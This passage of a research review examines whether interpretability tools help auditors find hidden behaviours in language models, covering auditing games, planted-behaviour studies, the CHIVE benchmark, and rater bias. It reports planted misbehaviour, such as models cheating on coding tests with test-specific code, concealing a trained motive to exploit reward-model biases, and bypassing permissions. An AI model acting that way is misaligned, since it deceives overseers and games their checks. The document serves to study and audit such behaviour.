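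Third, the auditor may see the evidence but not work out what it means. One behaviour was to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that worked only for the test cases. The SAE showed features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. Anyone who knew about the cheating could see that these features were relevant, but the auditor asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed it.

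This is a case where a good explanation does not lead to a better outcome. It also means the results depend on the auditor. Claude Haiku 4.5 is a relatively small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that the gap may narrow as auditors become more capable.

### Reading a hidden motivation from activations

Anthropic reported that natural-language autoencoders raised an AI auditor's success rate in an auditing game from under 3% to between 12% and 15%. The auditor investigated the model from Marks and colleagues' game, a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5.

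Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe how this model acquired its hidden motivation. It first trained on documents about a fictional academic paper listing 52 biases that all reward models supposedly share, such as a preference for recipes that include chocolate. Further training taught it to act on 47 of these biases and conceal why. The auditor won only if its report went beyond listing the odd behaviours and established that the model knew about these biases as a documented phenomenon.

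In a typical successful audit, the auditor asked the model for a recipe, noticed chocolate in it, and read descriptions of the activations across the model's reply. Some of these descriptions referred to known biases of reward models. The descriptions mainly helped the auditor connect behaviours to their common cause, and did not significantly increase the number of behaviours it found.

The benefit also depended on what else the auditor could search. When it could search only the early training data, which contained the documents about the fictional paper, it often found them almost immediately, and the autoencoder didn't help. When it could search all the training data, it looked mostly at the later stages, and the autoencoder helped. The autoencoder is therefore most useful when the data that would expose the problem is missing or hard to find.

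The autoencoder started as a copy of the target model, so it already contained some information about the fictional paper. Its training text didn't include the documents, but a description that mentioned reward models could have been based on this information as well as on the activation. A successful audit therefore shows that the tool can reveal information the target model has learned, but not that each description is faithful to its activation.

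The results also depend on the grading rules. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that an earlier grader gave too little credit to reports that relied on evidence from the model's internals, so they added a rule to correct this. They adjusted the grader until it matched their own judgements of 22 reports, then used it unchanged for every configuration. The result is good evidence that natural-language autoencoders can help in this game, but it comes from one target model.

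### How planting a behaviour affects the result

A tool may succeed in auditing games because planted behaviours are unusually easy to read. Sheshadri and colleagues cite work by Minder and colleagues showing that training on a narrow topic changes a small, interpretable part of what a model represents. A behaviour that emerged gradually during ordinary training might leave no such trace.

Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method used to plant a behaviour matters. They planted three harmless behaviours in two models of about a billion parameters each: believing false facts about baking cakes, preferring Italian food, and mentioning submarines whenever the topic was military. They used seven training methods and adjusted the training so that models given the same behaviour showed it about equally often. Otherwise, a behaviour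 might be easier to find simply because it was stronger.

An activation oracle then read each model's activations on prompts unrelated to the behaviour, usually comparing them with the activations from before the behaviour was planted. It could succeed only if the training had changed the activations even on these prompts. On average, it led to the right behaviour being identified 41.1% of the time.

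The researchers also trained "student" models to imitate the original models' replies. The students displayed the behaviours about as often as their teachers, but the oracle's average success rate fell to 16.3%. The rate was 5.6% for students whose teachers had learned the behaviour from pairs of better and worse replies. Szablewski and colleagues suggest that the unnatural style of the original training texts leaves a trace, which students don't pick up because they learn from ordinary-looking replies.

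Chance is unlikely to explain differences this large, since the results barely changed when the researchers retrained the cake models on the same data in a different order. But no planting method was consistently the easiest to read, and the ranking often changed with the behaviour or the base model. Researchers therefore have to test a tool on models made in several ways, because they cannot apply a standard correction to results from one planting method.

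The study shows that a tool can be much more likely to succeed on one model than on another that behaves the same way. It doesn't show how easily tools can read naturally acquired behaviours from a model. The models were small, and a student that learned to mention submarines may be no more like a model with a naturally acquired fault than its teacher is.

### Behaviours that nobody planted

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would This Change Your Answer?*, avoided the problem by studying behaviours that occur naturally. Nobody knows the true cause of such a behaviour in advance, but researchers can edit the prompt and measure whether the behaviour changes. Their automated system, CHIVE, does this in four steps:

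1. The target model answers thousands of prompts, mostly from real conversations with chatbots, 30 times each.
2. An investigator, Claude Opus 4.6, reads the replies and flags unexpected behaviours. For each one it writes a yes-or-no question that determines whether a reply shows the behaviour.
3. The investigator tests possible causes by editing the prompt, usually 10 to 15 times. The target answers each edited prompt 30 times, and another model applies the yes-or-no question to every reply.
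4. A judge scores how well the experiments support the investigator's explanation, and the system discards poorly supported ones.

In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain an animation script containing the function `randomNum(max, min)`. The function multiplies a random number between 0 and 1 by `max`, rounds down and adds `min`. If `max` is 10 and `min` is 2, rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives one from 2 to 11. Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9, as though `max` were the upper limit. Of 30 replies, 26 contained this kind of mistake.

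When the investigator renamed the parameters to `a` and `b`, Gemma made the mistake in only 1 of 30 replies. The renaming didn't change what the code did, so the original names had caused the mistake.

CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15. CHIVE leaves out edits with changes in between because the rates are uncertain. For a behaviour that occurs about half the time, the difference between two rates, each measured from 30 replies, has a standard deviation of about 13 points. The table applies these thresholds to some of the `randomNum` experiments.

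| Edit to the prompt | Replies with the mistake | Change | Claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rename the parameters `a` and `b` | 3% | 83 points | True |
| Rename them `range` and `offset` | 20% | 67 points | True |
| Ask Gemma to look for bugs | 43% | 43 points | Left out |
| Rename them `upper` and `lower` | 57% | 30 points | Left out |
| Add a comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | 13 points | False |
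| Show the function without the rest of the script | 93% | 7 points | False |

The false claims are not obviously false, because the investigator thought each edit was worth trying. Many people would expect the explanatory comment to fix the mistake.

The investigator also writes an explanation of each behaviour, but Karvonen and colleagues use only the measured changes to judge whether a claim is true, because the explanation may be partly wrong. In this case, the explanation lists the request to look for bugs under refuted hypotheses, although that edit halved the number of mistakes.

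For the main test, the researchers kept claims that had a concrete cause, changed only one thing and gave the same result when repeated. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma, slightly more than half of them true.

### What the tools added

The test is a counterfactual simulation with Claude Opus 4.8 as the predictor. It read the conversation, a description of the behaviour and how often it occurred, and the proposed edit, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. In the transcript-only baseline, it had no other information. In the other conditions, it could make up to five calls to an activation oracle, a natural-language autoencoder or an SAE with labelled features. It could not edit the prompt or change the activations, because that would have let it run the experiment, or something close to it, instead of predicting the result.

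The measure is AUROC (also called AUC), which here is the probability of ranking a true claim above a false one. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test with two other predictors.

| Information | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
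| With SAE | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

None of the tools improved any predictor's score, and two of them made Gemini's much worse. Nearly all of the predictor's ability came from reading the conversation. Without the transcript-only baseline, the score of 0.812 with an SAE would have looked like a success.

A null result is informative only if the study could have detected a benefit. With Opus 4.8, changing the number of tool calls or the amount of output per call gave differences between −0.012 and +0.004, and every 95% confidence interval included zero. The paper reports an interval of about ±0.02 for another comparison of two predictors on a similar number of claims, so a gain much larger than that would probably have been visible. The result was the same for a second target model, Qwen3-8B, with and without written reasoning, and when the researchers put back the claims they had filtered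 out. An overnight attempt by Claude Fable 5 to find better prompts and settings for the tools didn't help either.

The tools did affect the predictor's answers. With the natural-language autoencoder, the predictor changed its yes-or-no answer on 16% of the true claims and 10% of the false ones, mostly to predict no effect. Accuracy on false claims therefore rose from 74% to 81%, but accuracy on true claims fell from 73% to 63%. By these figures, overall accuracy fell by about 2 points.

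In the `randomNum` case, Karvonen and colleagues describe how the autoencoder's output helped by indicating that Gemma was probably generating a random integer between min and max, which pointed to the misleading names. In another case, the output misled the predictor. A user asked what kinds of goals streamers on the website Twitch set, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user had not mentioned. The autoencoder's descriptions referred to famous streamers, and xqc is one, so the predictor concluded that Gemma had chosen a famous name. But Gemma had copied "xqc" from the default setting of an unrelated tool in the prompt, and changing that setting eliminated the behaviour. Without the autoencoder, the predictor had noticed the default setting and answered correctly.

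Karvonen and colleagues also tested models' own explanations of their behaviour on claims of this kind. The explanations did not help any of five predictors. Training the models on the investigator's explanations made their own explanations more useful to weak predictors, but these explanations misled strong predictors with confident, specific statements that were often wrong. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that Mayne and colleagues found clearer gains because the models in that study mostly classified people's records, whereas CHIVE covers unusual behaviours on open-ended prompts.

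### Why the studies disagree

Activation oracles and natural-language autoencoders helped in some auditing games but not with CHIVE's claims. Karvonen and colleagues attribute this to the fact that a planted behaviour often shows up as something that doesn't belong in the conversation. For example, the secret word in a game of Taboo appears nowhere in the text, so a tool that reports it gives the auditor new information. By contrast, the names `max` and `min` are already in the transcript, and the predictor needs to know whether they caused the mistake.

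The tools almost never provide this. A language model that checked the natural-language autoencoder's output found an explicit statement of the cause for only 3 of 479 true claims. Vaguer hints appeared for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones, but adding them to the transcript-only prediction raised AUROC by only 0.001. The hints mostly repeated what the predictor could infer from the conversation.

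The two kinds of study also involve different tasks. An auditor in a game has to think of the right hypothesis among many, while a predictor in CHIVE only has to judge a hypothesis that someone else has proposed. A tool could be good for suggesting hypotheses but poor for testing them. CHIVE's results therefore don't contradict the success of natural-language autoencoders in Marks and colleagues' game, but they show that this success doesn't carry over to explaining ordinary behaviour.

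For SAEs, results differ even between auditing games, and this seems to be mainly because the SAEs were trained on different data. Szablewski and colleagues report that the teams in Marks and colleagues' game used SAE features to help identify the hidden objective. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that an earlier AI auditor also succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the target model, but failed with one trained without the documents about the fictional paper. Their own SAE, trained only on generic text, didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias.

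An SAE can describe an activation only in terms of the features in its dictionary, and it is unlikely to have a feature for an idea that rarely or never appeared in its training data. This may also explain the AuditBench example, since AI regulation is a common enough topic that a general-purpose SAE would probably have features for it. The limitation is serious for auditors, who may not have the data that caused a fault. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the SAE that succeeded may have worked partly as a way of searching the training data.

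### Causal claims in system cards

Anyone who can run the model can answer CHIVE's questions without an interpretability tool, by editing the prompt and seeing what happens. Karvonen and colleagues therefore describe the test as a proxy. Tools matter most when auditors can't check the answer this way, for example when they want to know whether a model behaved well only because it suspected it was being tested. But researchers need known answers to evaluate a tool, so they have to use cases they can check.

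Karvonen and colleagues give several reasons why tools might do better in real audits. Most of CHIVE's behaviours are simple, such as a coding mistake or an odd choice in a story, and a model may represent what it is doing more clearly when it writes code to fool a grader. Auditors can also concentrate on cases where a tool's output is unusually specific or surprising, whereas CHIVE averages over all cases. The highest achievable score is also unknown, because some edits may have effects that nobody could predict without trying them. These reasons are not evidence that the tools work in real audits, and the researchers consider failure on simple, checkable behaviours a bad sign for harder ones.

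The result is directly relevant to system cards, the reports that AI companies publish about how they tested a model. Anthropic uses activation-reading tools to support some claims in its system cards, often claims about what a model believed, such as that it regarded bypassing its permissions as legitimate. That claim is reassuring only if it implies a causal one, that the model would not have bypassed its permissions if it had thought doing so was illegitimate. Karvonen and colleagues conclude that causal claims based on these tools' outputs are only suggestive, and that researchers should ideally confirm them by changing the prompt or the activations.

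They also note that most of these case studies don't report what someone could have concluded from the transcript alone, so readers usually can't tell how much the tool added. They suggest reporting what the transcript shows separately from what only the tool revealed.

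## Guarding against bias when researchers rate their own methods

The people who test an interpretability method are often the people who invented it. They understand it best, but they also hope it works. Testing explanations involves many small judgements, and researchers who settle each doubtful case slightly in their own method's favour can reach a misleading result without being dishonest.

### Where bias can enter

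Bias can enter through the choice of examples, before rating begins. For *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), crowdworkers rated the interpretability of SAE features from 0 to 100. Random features averaged 52.8. The 30 features that mattered most to the model on a grammar task averaged 62.3, and the 30 that mattered most on a task using people's biographies averaged 81.5. The paper reports all three averages, but someone who saw only the features from the biography task would greatly overestimate how interpretable SAE features usually are.

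Researchers also choose which comparison to emphasise. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) compared ordinary SAEs with a new "gated" design, which decides separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. Raters marked each feature as interpretable (2 points), maybe interpretable (1) or not (0). Gated features scored 0.13 points higher on average (p = .060). The difference was 0.40 points (p = .003) for SAEs trained on the MLP layers, which contain a model's neurons, and close to zero for the other two places in the model. The researchers made the overall result their main finding and put the breakdown in an appendix. If they had studied only the MLP layers, they would have reported a clear advantage for their own design.

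A change to the metric can favour one side even when there are good reasons for the change, because researchers are more likely to look for faults in a metric when their own method scores poorly on it. This concern applies to the rule that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues added to their auditing game to give more credit to evidence from a model's internals, even though the rule may well have been right.

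Researchers also tend to put more time and computing power into their own method than into the baseline. Gated SAEs take up to 50% more compute to train than ordinary SAEs of the same size, so Rajamanoharan and colleagues gave the ordinary SAEs 50% more features to keep the new design from winning through extra compute alone.

Authors' hopes can affect the result most directly when they rate their own method's output. For *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), two of the authors examined 30 random features from each SAE together and decided which were interpretable. They called a feature interpretable only if it showed a clear pattern in all 20 of its strongest examples and in weaker ones. They acknowledge that they may still have been overconfident about some features and missed more abstract patterns in others.

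Finally, researchers can bias a result by choosing when to stop collecting ratings. If they get a p-value of .060, they may be tempted to recruit a few more raters and test again. Suppose two methods are equally good, and researchers collect ratings in five equal batches, test after each batch and stop as soon as the p-value falls below .05. They would find a false difference about 14% of the time instead of 5%. Rajamanoharan and colleagues reported their p-value of .060 and concluded only that gated features were at least comparable.

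### Who rated the explanations

Blinding means keeping raters from knowing which method produced what they rate. The table shows who did the rating in six papers about sparse autoencoders (SAEs). One of them, *Jumping Ahead* (2024), introduced the JumpReLU SAE and compared it with two existing designs.

| Paper | Raters | What they rated | Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One author | 162 features and neurons | Blinding, random sampling |
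| *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* | Two authors together | 30 features from each SAE | Random sampling |
| Rajamanoharan and colleagues | Five experts for one model, seven for another | 342 features | Blinding, random sampling |
| *Jumping Ahead* | Five people | Features from 81 SAEs | Blinding |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | Crowdworkers | Random and selected features | Outside raters |
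| *C²R* | Three paid people recruited at a university | 30 features | Outside raters |

The rater in Bricken and colleagues' study had also helped write the scoring rubric, which awarded up to 14 points for criteria such as how specific an interpretation was and how well it fitted the activations. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, so the rater could not guess what a typical neuron represented. Blinding may not have worked perfectly, because an expert who expects neurons to respond to several unrelated patterns could often have recognised a neuron. But bias is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap, and Claude also predicted the activations of features better than those of neurons.

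Rajamanoharan and colleagues do not say whether their raters were authors, although they thank someone outside the author list for help with labelling features. The raters saw features in random order without knowing which SAE each one came from. A debugging problem revealed which Gemma features came from attention layers, but not whether the SAE was gated. In the statistical tests, some raters appeared more generous than others. This should not have favoured either design, because each person rated equal numbers of gated and ordinary features from each part of the model.

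In both blinded comparisons of SAE designs, the researchers' own new design did not clearly win. The raters for *Jumping Ahead* found all three designs about equally interpretable. Blinding may have prevented a false win in these studies, but nobody can tell without unblinded ratings of the same features.

### How much unblinded raters exaggerate

Medical researchers have measured this kind of bias directly. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson's group collected clinical trials in which one assessor knew which treatment each patient had received and another did not. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012) covers yes-or-no outcomes that require judgement. On average, the unblinded assessors exaggerated the treatment's effect by 36%, measured as an odds ratio. They did this by misclassifying only about 3% of the patients in a typical trial.

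An invented example shows how so few errors can matter so much. Suppose a blinded rater judges 100 features from a new method and 100 from an old one, and finds 85 of each interpretable. An unblinded rater gives the new method the benefit of the doubt on three features and is stricter with the old one on three. The totals become 88 and 82. The odds that a feature is uninterpretable are now 12/88 for the new method and 18/82 for the old one:

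odds ratio = (12/88) / (18/82) ≈ 0.62

The blinded rater's odds ratio was 1, so the unblinded rater exaggerated the new method's advantage by 38%, which is close to the average exaggeration in the clinical trials. The unblinded rater did this by changing 3% of the ratings.

The two raters in this example agree on 97% of the features, so high agreement does not rule out bias. Bias depends on whether the disagreements mostly favour one method. In the 12 clinical trials with the necessary data, blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of assessments. Most of their disagreements presumably cancelled out, leaving a small share that consistently favoured the treatment.

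A larger analysis of 66 trials and 9,451 patients, by Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues, found an average exaggeration of 29%. These studies make comparisons within trials, which are more convincing than comparisons between blinded trials and other trials. Hróbjartsson points out in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* that blinded trials may also have better methods and larger samples. *The impact of blinding on trial results* likewise rates the evidence from comparisons within trials as moderately certain and the evidence from comparisons between trials as less certain.

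The size of the bias depends on how much judgement the outcome requires. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect in analyses that pooled objective and subjective outcomes, but clear exaggeration for subjective ones. Similar bias is plausible when researchers rate whether a feature is "interpretable", because that rating is subjective. If they instead score whether a person correctly predicted a recorded activation, the outcome is objective, and knowing which method produced the label cannot change the score.

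The 36% figure does not apply directly to interpretability, because researchers rating their own method may have a larger stake in the result than a doctor assessing a patient, but a strict rubric may leave them less room for judgement. Researchers could measure the bias by showing the same features to two groups of experts and telling only one group which method each feature came from.

### Claims that authors don't test

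Many papers have no human ratings that could be biased, because they don't test their explanations on people. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025) worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers containing terms related to explainability or interpretability. Only 253 also contained terms suggesting that people had taken part in an evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7% of the total) reported some kind of human study.

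The true share of papers with human studies is probably higher, since a search for particular terms will miss studies that describe their participants in other words. Some of the 18,254 papers may also make no claim about helping people, so they would not have needed a human study. But even if the search missed nine out of ten human studies, the share would be only 7%.

Researchers can also leave a claim untested by reporting a result that doesn't bear on it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, examined this problem for causal claims, such as the claim that a group of components produces a behaviour. Researchers often support such a claim by changing the components' activations and showing that the output changes. This result supports the claim only under certain assumptions, for example that the change did not activate a normally unused route through the model. Lin and Liu call these identification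 assumptions and argue that papers should state them.

Lin and Liu audited ten papers, including those by Bricken and colleagues and by Templeton and colleagues. None had a section on identification assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a good score on some metric as support for a causal claim without distinguishing the two, and another three did so in part. None included a test that Lin and Liu thought could have proved the claim wrong. This leaves room for bias, because researchers who have not said what would count against their claim can interpret almost any result as support.

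Lin and Liu chose these ten papers deliberately, and only one person coded them, so the counts don't show how common the problem is. Their larger audit, of 30 papers, doesn't show this either. Two coders again found no section on identification assumptions, but this was almost inevitable because they read only titles, abstracts and publication details, and an abstract has no room for such a section. The coders also judged that 19 or 26 of the 30 papers used a metric in place of stated assumptions, depending on how Lin and Liu resolved disagreements. Cohen's kappa for this judgement was 0.43.

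The audit also illustrates the problem with authors rating evidence for their own claims. In a further check, one author, who had not seen the earlier codes but knew what the paper was arguing, coded 20 of the abstracts and found the substitution in 16. When another coder later went through all 30 records, agreement with the stricter set of codes was low (kappa = 0.25). The ten papers whose full text the coder searched are therefore better evidence than the larger sample, although ten is a small number.

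### When one company's models do the rating

Using a language model as the rater instead of the researchers removes the rater's personal stake in the result, but language models have their own biases. One is self-preference, a tendency to rate their own output too highly. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng et al., 2023) compared language models' judgements of chatbot replies with people's. GPT-4 gave its own replies a win rate about 10% higher than people did, and an early version of Claude gave its own about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and Zheng and colleagues thought they had too little data to be sure of a general bias.

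*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) investigated whether models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Models such as GPT-4 could often tell their own summaries from those of other writers, and models trained to do this better also favoured their own summaries more strongly. Both studies used models that are now old, and neither tested explanations of features, so the size of the effect in current interpretability work is uncertain.

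Self-preference, a model's tendency to rate its own writing more highly, has less effect on tests with an independent answer key. When a model scores a label by using it to predict recorded activations, the score depends on how accurate the predictions are. Ratings of clarity or faithfulness have no such key, so nothing corrects the bias.

A second model from the same company is a weak check, because the two models may share training data and tendencies. For *C²R*, the close agreement between GPT-5-mini and GPT-5, both from OpenAI, does not rule out a shared preference. Repeating the check with a model from another company would be more informative.

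CHIVE, the system that tested whether interpretability tools help predict a model's behaviour, used Anthropic's models at nearly every step. Claude models investigated the behaviours, predicted the outcomes, judged the evidence, decided whether each reply showed the behaviour, described the edits to the prompts and selected which experiments to turn into claims. Karvonen and colleagues limited the resulting bias by relying on measured changes and repeating the predictions with other companies' models. They also hid the edits' effects from the model that described the edits.

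These precautions do not cover the choice of hypotheses. Claude proposed every edit after reading the conversation, so the test may contain few causes that a language model would not think of from the text alone. A tool that reads activations would be most valuable for finding those causes, so CHIVE may have found that the tools added nothing partly because of which hypotheses it included.

### Guessing the cause without the tool

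Supporters of interpretability tools often say the tools are useful for suggesting hypotheses that researchers can then test by other means. The evidence is usually a case study in which a tool pointed to a cause that turned out to be right. Such a case is convincing only if researchers would not have thought of the cause without the tool, which is hard for authors to judge when they already know the answer.

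Karvonen and colleagues tested this in an appendix to the CHIVE paper, using four case studies that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had published about natural-language autoencoders:

- A model replied in Russian to a prompt in English. The cause was faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.
- A model gave the right answer to a calculation and ignored a wrong result from its calculator. It had already worked out the answer while reading the problem.
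- A model completed a rhyming couplet. It had planned a rhyme word by the end of the first line.
- A model kept stating a wrong answer although its own reasoning reached the right one. It had memorised the problem with a wrong answer during training.

They described each behaviour without giving its cause, and asked two older versions of Claude for their five best guesses at the cause. Each model tried ten times per behaviour. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, judged whether a guess matched the published cause. The table shows how many of the ten attempts had a correct first guess, and how many had a correct guess among the first three.

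| Behaviour | Opus 4.1: first guess | Opus 4.1: first three | Opus 4.5: first guess | Opus 4.5: first three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replying in Russian | 9 | 10 | 3 | 6 |
| Ignoring the calculator | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Planning a rhyme | 2 | 8 | 7 | 10 |
| Repeating a wrong answer | 10 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

The published cause was the first guess in 57 of the 80 attempts and among the first three in 74. Both models finished training before the case studies came out, so neither could have memorised them. However, in 2025 Anthropic had already described Claude planning rhymes, and Opus 4.5 may have learned about that during training.

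The result weakens the claim that the tool discovered something surprising, but the test has the same kind of weakness as the case studies it examines. The researchers knew the causes when they wrote the descriptions, and the way someone describes a behaviour can hint at its cause. For example, saying that the model ignored an incorrect calculator result suggests that it had another source for the answer. A fairer test would have someone who doesn't know the cause write the description from the transcript. The judge could also have been too generous in matching guesses to causes. Giving it the same guesses with some plausible but wrong causes would show how often it accepts a bad match.

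Someone given three good guesses still has to find out which is right. Karvonen and colleagues expect that a leading model can nearly always produce a roughly correct hypothesis within 10 to 100 guesses. If so, they argue, telling right hypotheses from wrong ones is an important skill to improve. When researchers can test a guess by editing the prompt, testing a long list costs little. CHIVE's investigations each cost about $1 in Claude fees and included 10 to 15 experiments, so 100 experiments would cost less than $10, excluding the cost of running the target model. But editing a prompt cannot confirm that the training data contained untranslated replies. A tool that shortened the list would save more work in such cases, and a study could measure this by comparing how long investigators take to confirm the cause with and without the tool.

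Karvonen and colleagues also accept that tools may help in other ways, such as scanning many transcripts for unusual activations or suggesting what someone has planted in a model. Their test covers only explanations of a behaviour someone has already noticed.

### Why researchers still test their own tools

Outside raters are not always better at judging features than the researchers themselves. Bricken and colleagues found three features that were active on base64, a way of writing data as letters, digits and symbols. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits, but the third seemed to follow no rule. The researchers decoded the strings and discovered that the third feature responded to base64 that contained ordinary text. A crowdworker with a few minutes for each feature would probably have marked it as uninterpretable.

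Authors also have access that others lack, since companies rarely let outsiders read the activations of their commercial models. Early in a project, researchers have to look at many rough results quickly to decide what to try next. Recruiting outside raters for every version of an SAE would slow this down without much benefit, because nobody else relies on those results. Researchers need independent checks when they use the results to persuade other people.

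Researchers sometimes publish results that count against their own tools. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had developed gated sparse autoencoders (SAEs), published *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders on Downstream Tasks*. The team had tried to detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data. Simple classifiers trained directly on the model's activations did better than classifiers that used SAE features. The team said it would give SAE research lower priority.

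This finding is more informative than a high interpretability score would have been, because the team compared SAEs with a strong, simple alternative on a task that mattered. It applies to detecting a known concept, for which researchers can collect labelled examples. It is weaker evidence about whether SAEs can help someone notice a concept they were not looking for.

In another example, the CHIVE paper's four authors had all helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on natural-language autoencoders, yet they reported that neither tool helped. They ran an overnight search for better prompts and settings, so any imbalance in effort probably favoured the tools. But they also had an interest in the tools failing, because the paper introduces CHIVE and suggests training better tools on its data, and both seem more necessary if existing tools fail.

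Published failures show that authors can be honest about their own methods. Readers can't tell how often authors are honest, because they can't count any teams that found no benefit and moved on without writing a paper.

### What the remedies can fix

The easiest remedy for biased ratings is blinding, which means hiding the names of the methods and shuffling the order. Raters may still recognise a method from its output, especially when one method produces fluent paragraphs and the other produces short labels. Researchers can check whether the blinding worked by asking raters to guess the method after each rating. If it didn't work, researchers can ask for predictions instead of ratings.

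Practice in medicine suggests that difficulty is a weak reason not to blind raters. Patients in a psychotherapy trial usually know which treatment they are getting, yet *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* found that 44 of 52 such trials blinded the outcome assessors, including all 18 that relied on an assessor's ratings. Five of those 18 did not explain how they kept the assessors blind, so a paper that mentions blinding should also describe how it was done.

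Random sampling prevents authors from showing only their best features, but the result depends on what they sample from. Bricken and colleagues left out 460 of their 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. If 80% of the remaining features were interpretable and none of the excluded ones were, 71% of the SAE's features would be interpretable. Papers should therefore report how many features they excluded and why. The sample also has to be large enough to give a precise estimate. If raters find 24 of 30 random features interpretable, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 63% to 90%.

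Researchers can guard against tuning a method to the test by setting aside some tasks until they have finished adjusting it. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a refusal feature that researchers had identified in chat data but that failed to generalise to ordinary web text. Testing on more chat data would not have revealed this. Held-out tasks therefore need to differ from the development tasks in the ways that real uses will. They also offer no protection if researchers chose both sets of tasks to suit the method.

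Researchers who preregister a study publish their plan before they collect the data. The plan specifies which features they will sample, what the main measure is, how they will analyse it and when they will stop collecting data. In the gated SAE study, for example, a plan could have specified whether the main result would be the overall difference or the difference for MLP layers. It could also have justified the one-sided test, which tested only whether gated features were better. A two-sided test would have given a p-value of about .12 instead of .060.

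Preregistration doesn't suit the early stage of a project, when researchers don't know what they are looking for. They can explore first and then preregister a test of what they found on new features or models. The plan helps only if reviewers compare it with the finished paper. Lin and Liu propose a similar rule for causal claims, which would require a section listing each assumption and what finding would count against it. They acknowledge that these sections could become boilerplate.

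Outside raters have less reason to favour a method, but the authors still choose what the raters see. The crowdworkers for *Sparse Feature Circuits* had no obvious stake in the results, yet their average rating rose by almost 29 points when the features came from the biography task instead of a random sample. Outsiders may also miss patterns that take expertise to recognise. Experts from another research group could solve both problems if they chose the sample themselves and rated it blind. Blinding would also help because these experts may have rival methods.

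Public competitions go further by having the organisers, rather than the researchers being rated, choose the task and metric. The organisers keep the answers secret, and each team prepares its own method, so no method is neglected as a mere baseline. The auditing game that Marks and colleagues ran with four teams worked somewhat like this, although its purpose was not to rank tools. Because the organisers must know the answers, they usually have to plant behaviours in the model, and some tools may detect these more easily than natural ones. Teams also differ in skill and resources. Organisers could reduce this problem by asking each team to submit a tool instead of an answer, then giving every tool to the same investigators.

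## Designing a study that can show whether explanations help

Suppose a company's language model answers questions about contracts, and its engineers want to predict which questions it will get wrong. A new tool shows them the labels of the ten SAE features most active while the model reads a question. Researchers could run an experiment to test whether the labels help engineers predict errors, but they have to make most of the important decisions before recruiting participants.

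### The quantity to estimate

The researchers first have to specify the users, the task, the outcome and the comparison:

- **Users:** engineers who maintain the company's model
- **Task:** read a question from the company's logs and predict, within 90 seconds, whether the model will answer it wrongly
- **Outcome:** the share of predictions that are correct
- **Main comparison:** seeing labels or sending the model a few test messages

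The study should estimate engineers' average accuracy with labels minus their average accuracy with test messages. Engineers can already send the model test messages, so labels are worth adopting only if they lead to higher accuracy. Many studies use an easier test. Suh and colleagues found that many papers only asked people whether a method was explainable, or compared it with a clearly worse explanation, such as one with grammatical errors.

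If a model gets 5% of questions wrong, always predicting that it will be right scores 95%. Researchers should therefore test with equal numbers of the model's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did, so that this strategy scores only 50%.

They also have to decide how large an improvement would matter. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, recommend planning for the smallest difference worth having. Suppose engineers with test messages recognise 60% of failures and 60% of successes. Among 1,000 ordinary questions, they would catch 30 of the 50 failures and raise 380 false alarms. If they recognised 70% of each, they would catch 35 failures and raise 285 false alarms. If the company thinks this improvement would justify the cost of the tool but a smaller one might not, the study should be able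 to detect a rise from 60% to 70%.

### What each arm isolates

The researchers randomly assign each engineer to one of four groups, or arms. Nobody takes part in two arms, because engineers who have seen the labels might remember what they learned about the model.

| Arm | What engineers get besides the question | What comparing it with the label arm shows |
|---|---|---|
| No explanation | Nothing | The total effect of showing labels |
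| Placebo explanation | Labels from a different question | Whether it matters what the labels say |
| Cheap alternative | Up to three test messages to the model | Whether labels beat what engineers can already do |
| Explanation | The question's own labels | – |

Engineers in the third arm may send the model related questions but not the test question, because they would then be checking the model's answer instead of predicting it. The researchers would need a fifth arm, where engineers get labels and can also query the model, to find out whether labels add anything for engineers who query it.

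The placebo arm is necessary because an explanation can change people's answers just by making them look longer or more carefully. *Explanations are a Means to an End* re-analysed an experiment on deceptive hotel reviews in which three kinds of explanation improved decisions. One of them was a heat map that highlighted random words. It raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, compared with 10 for real heat maps. Without the random maps, readers would probably have credited all 10 points to the information in the real ones.

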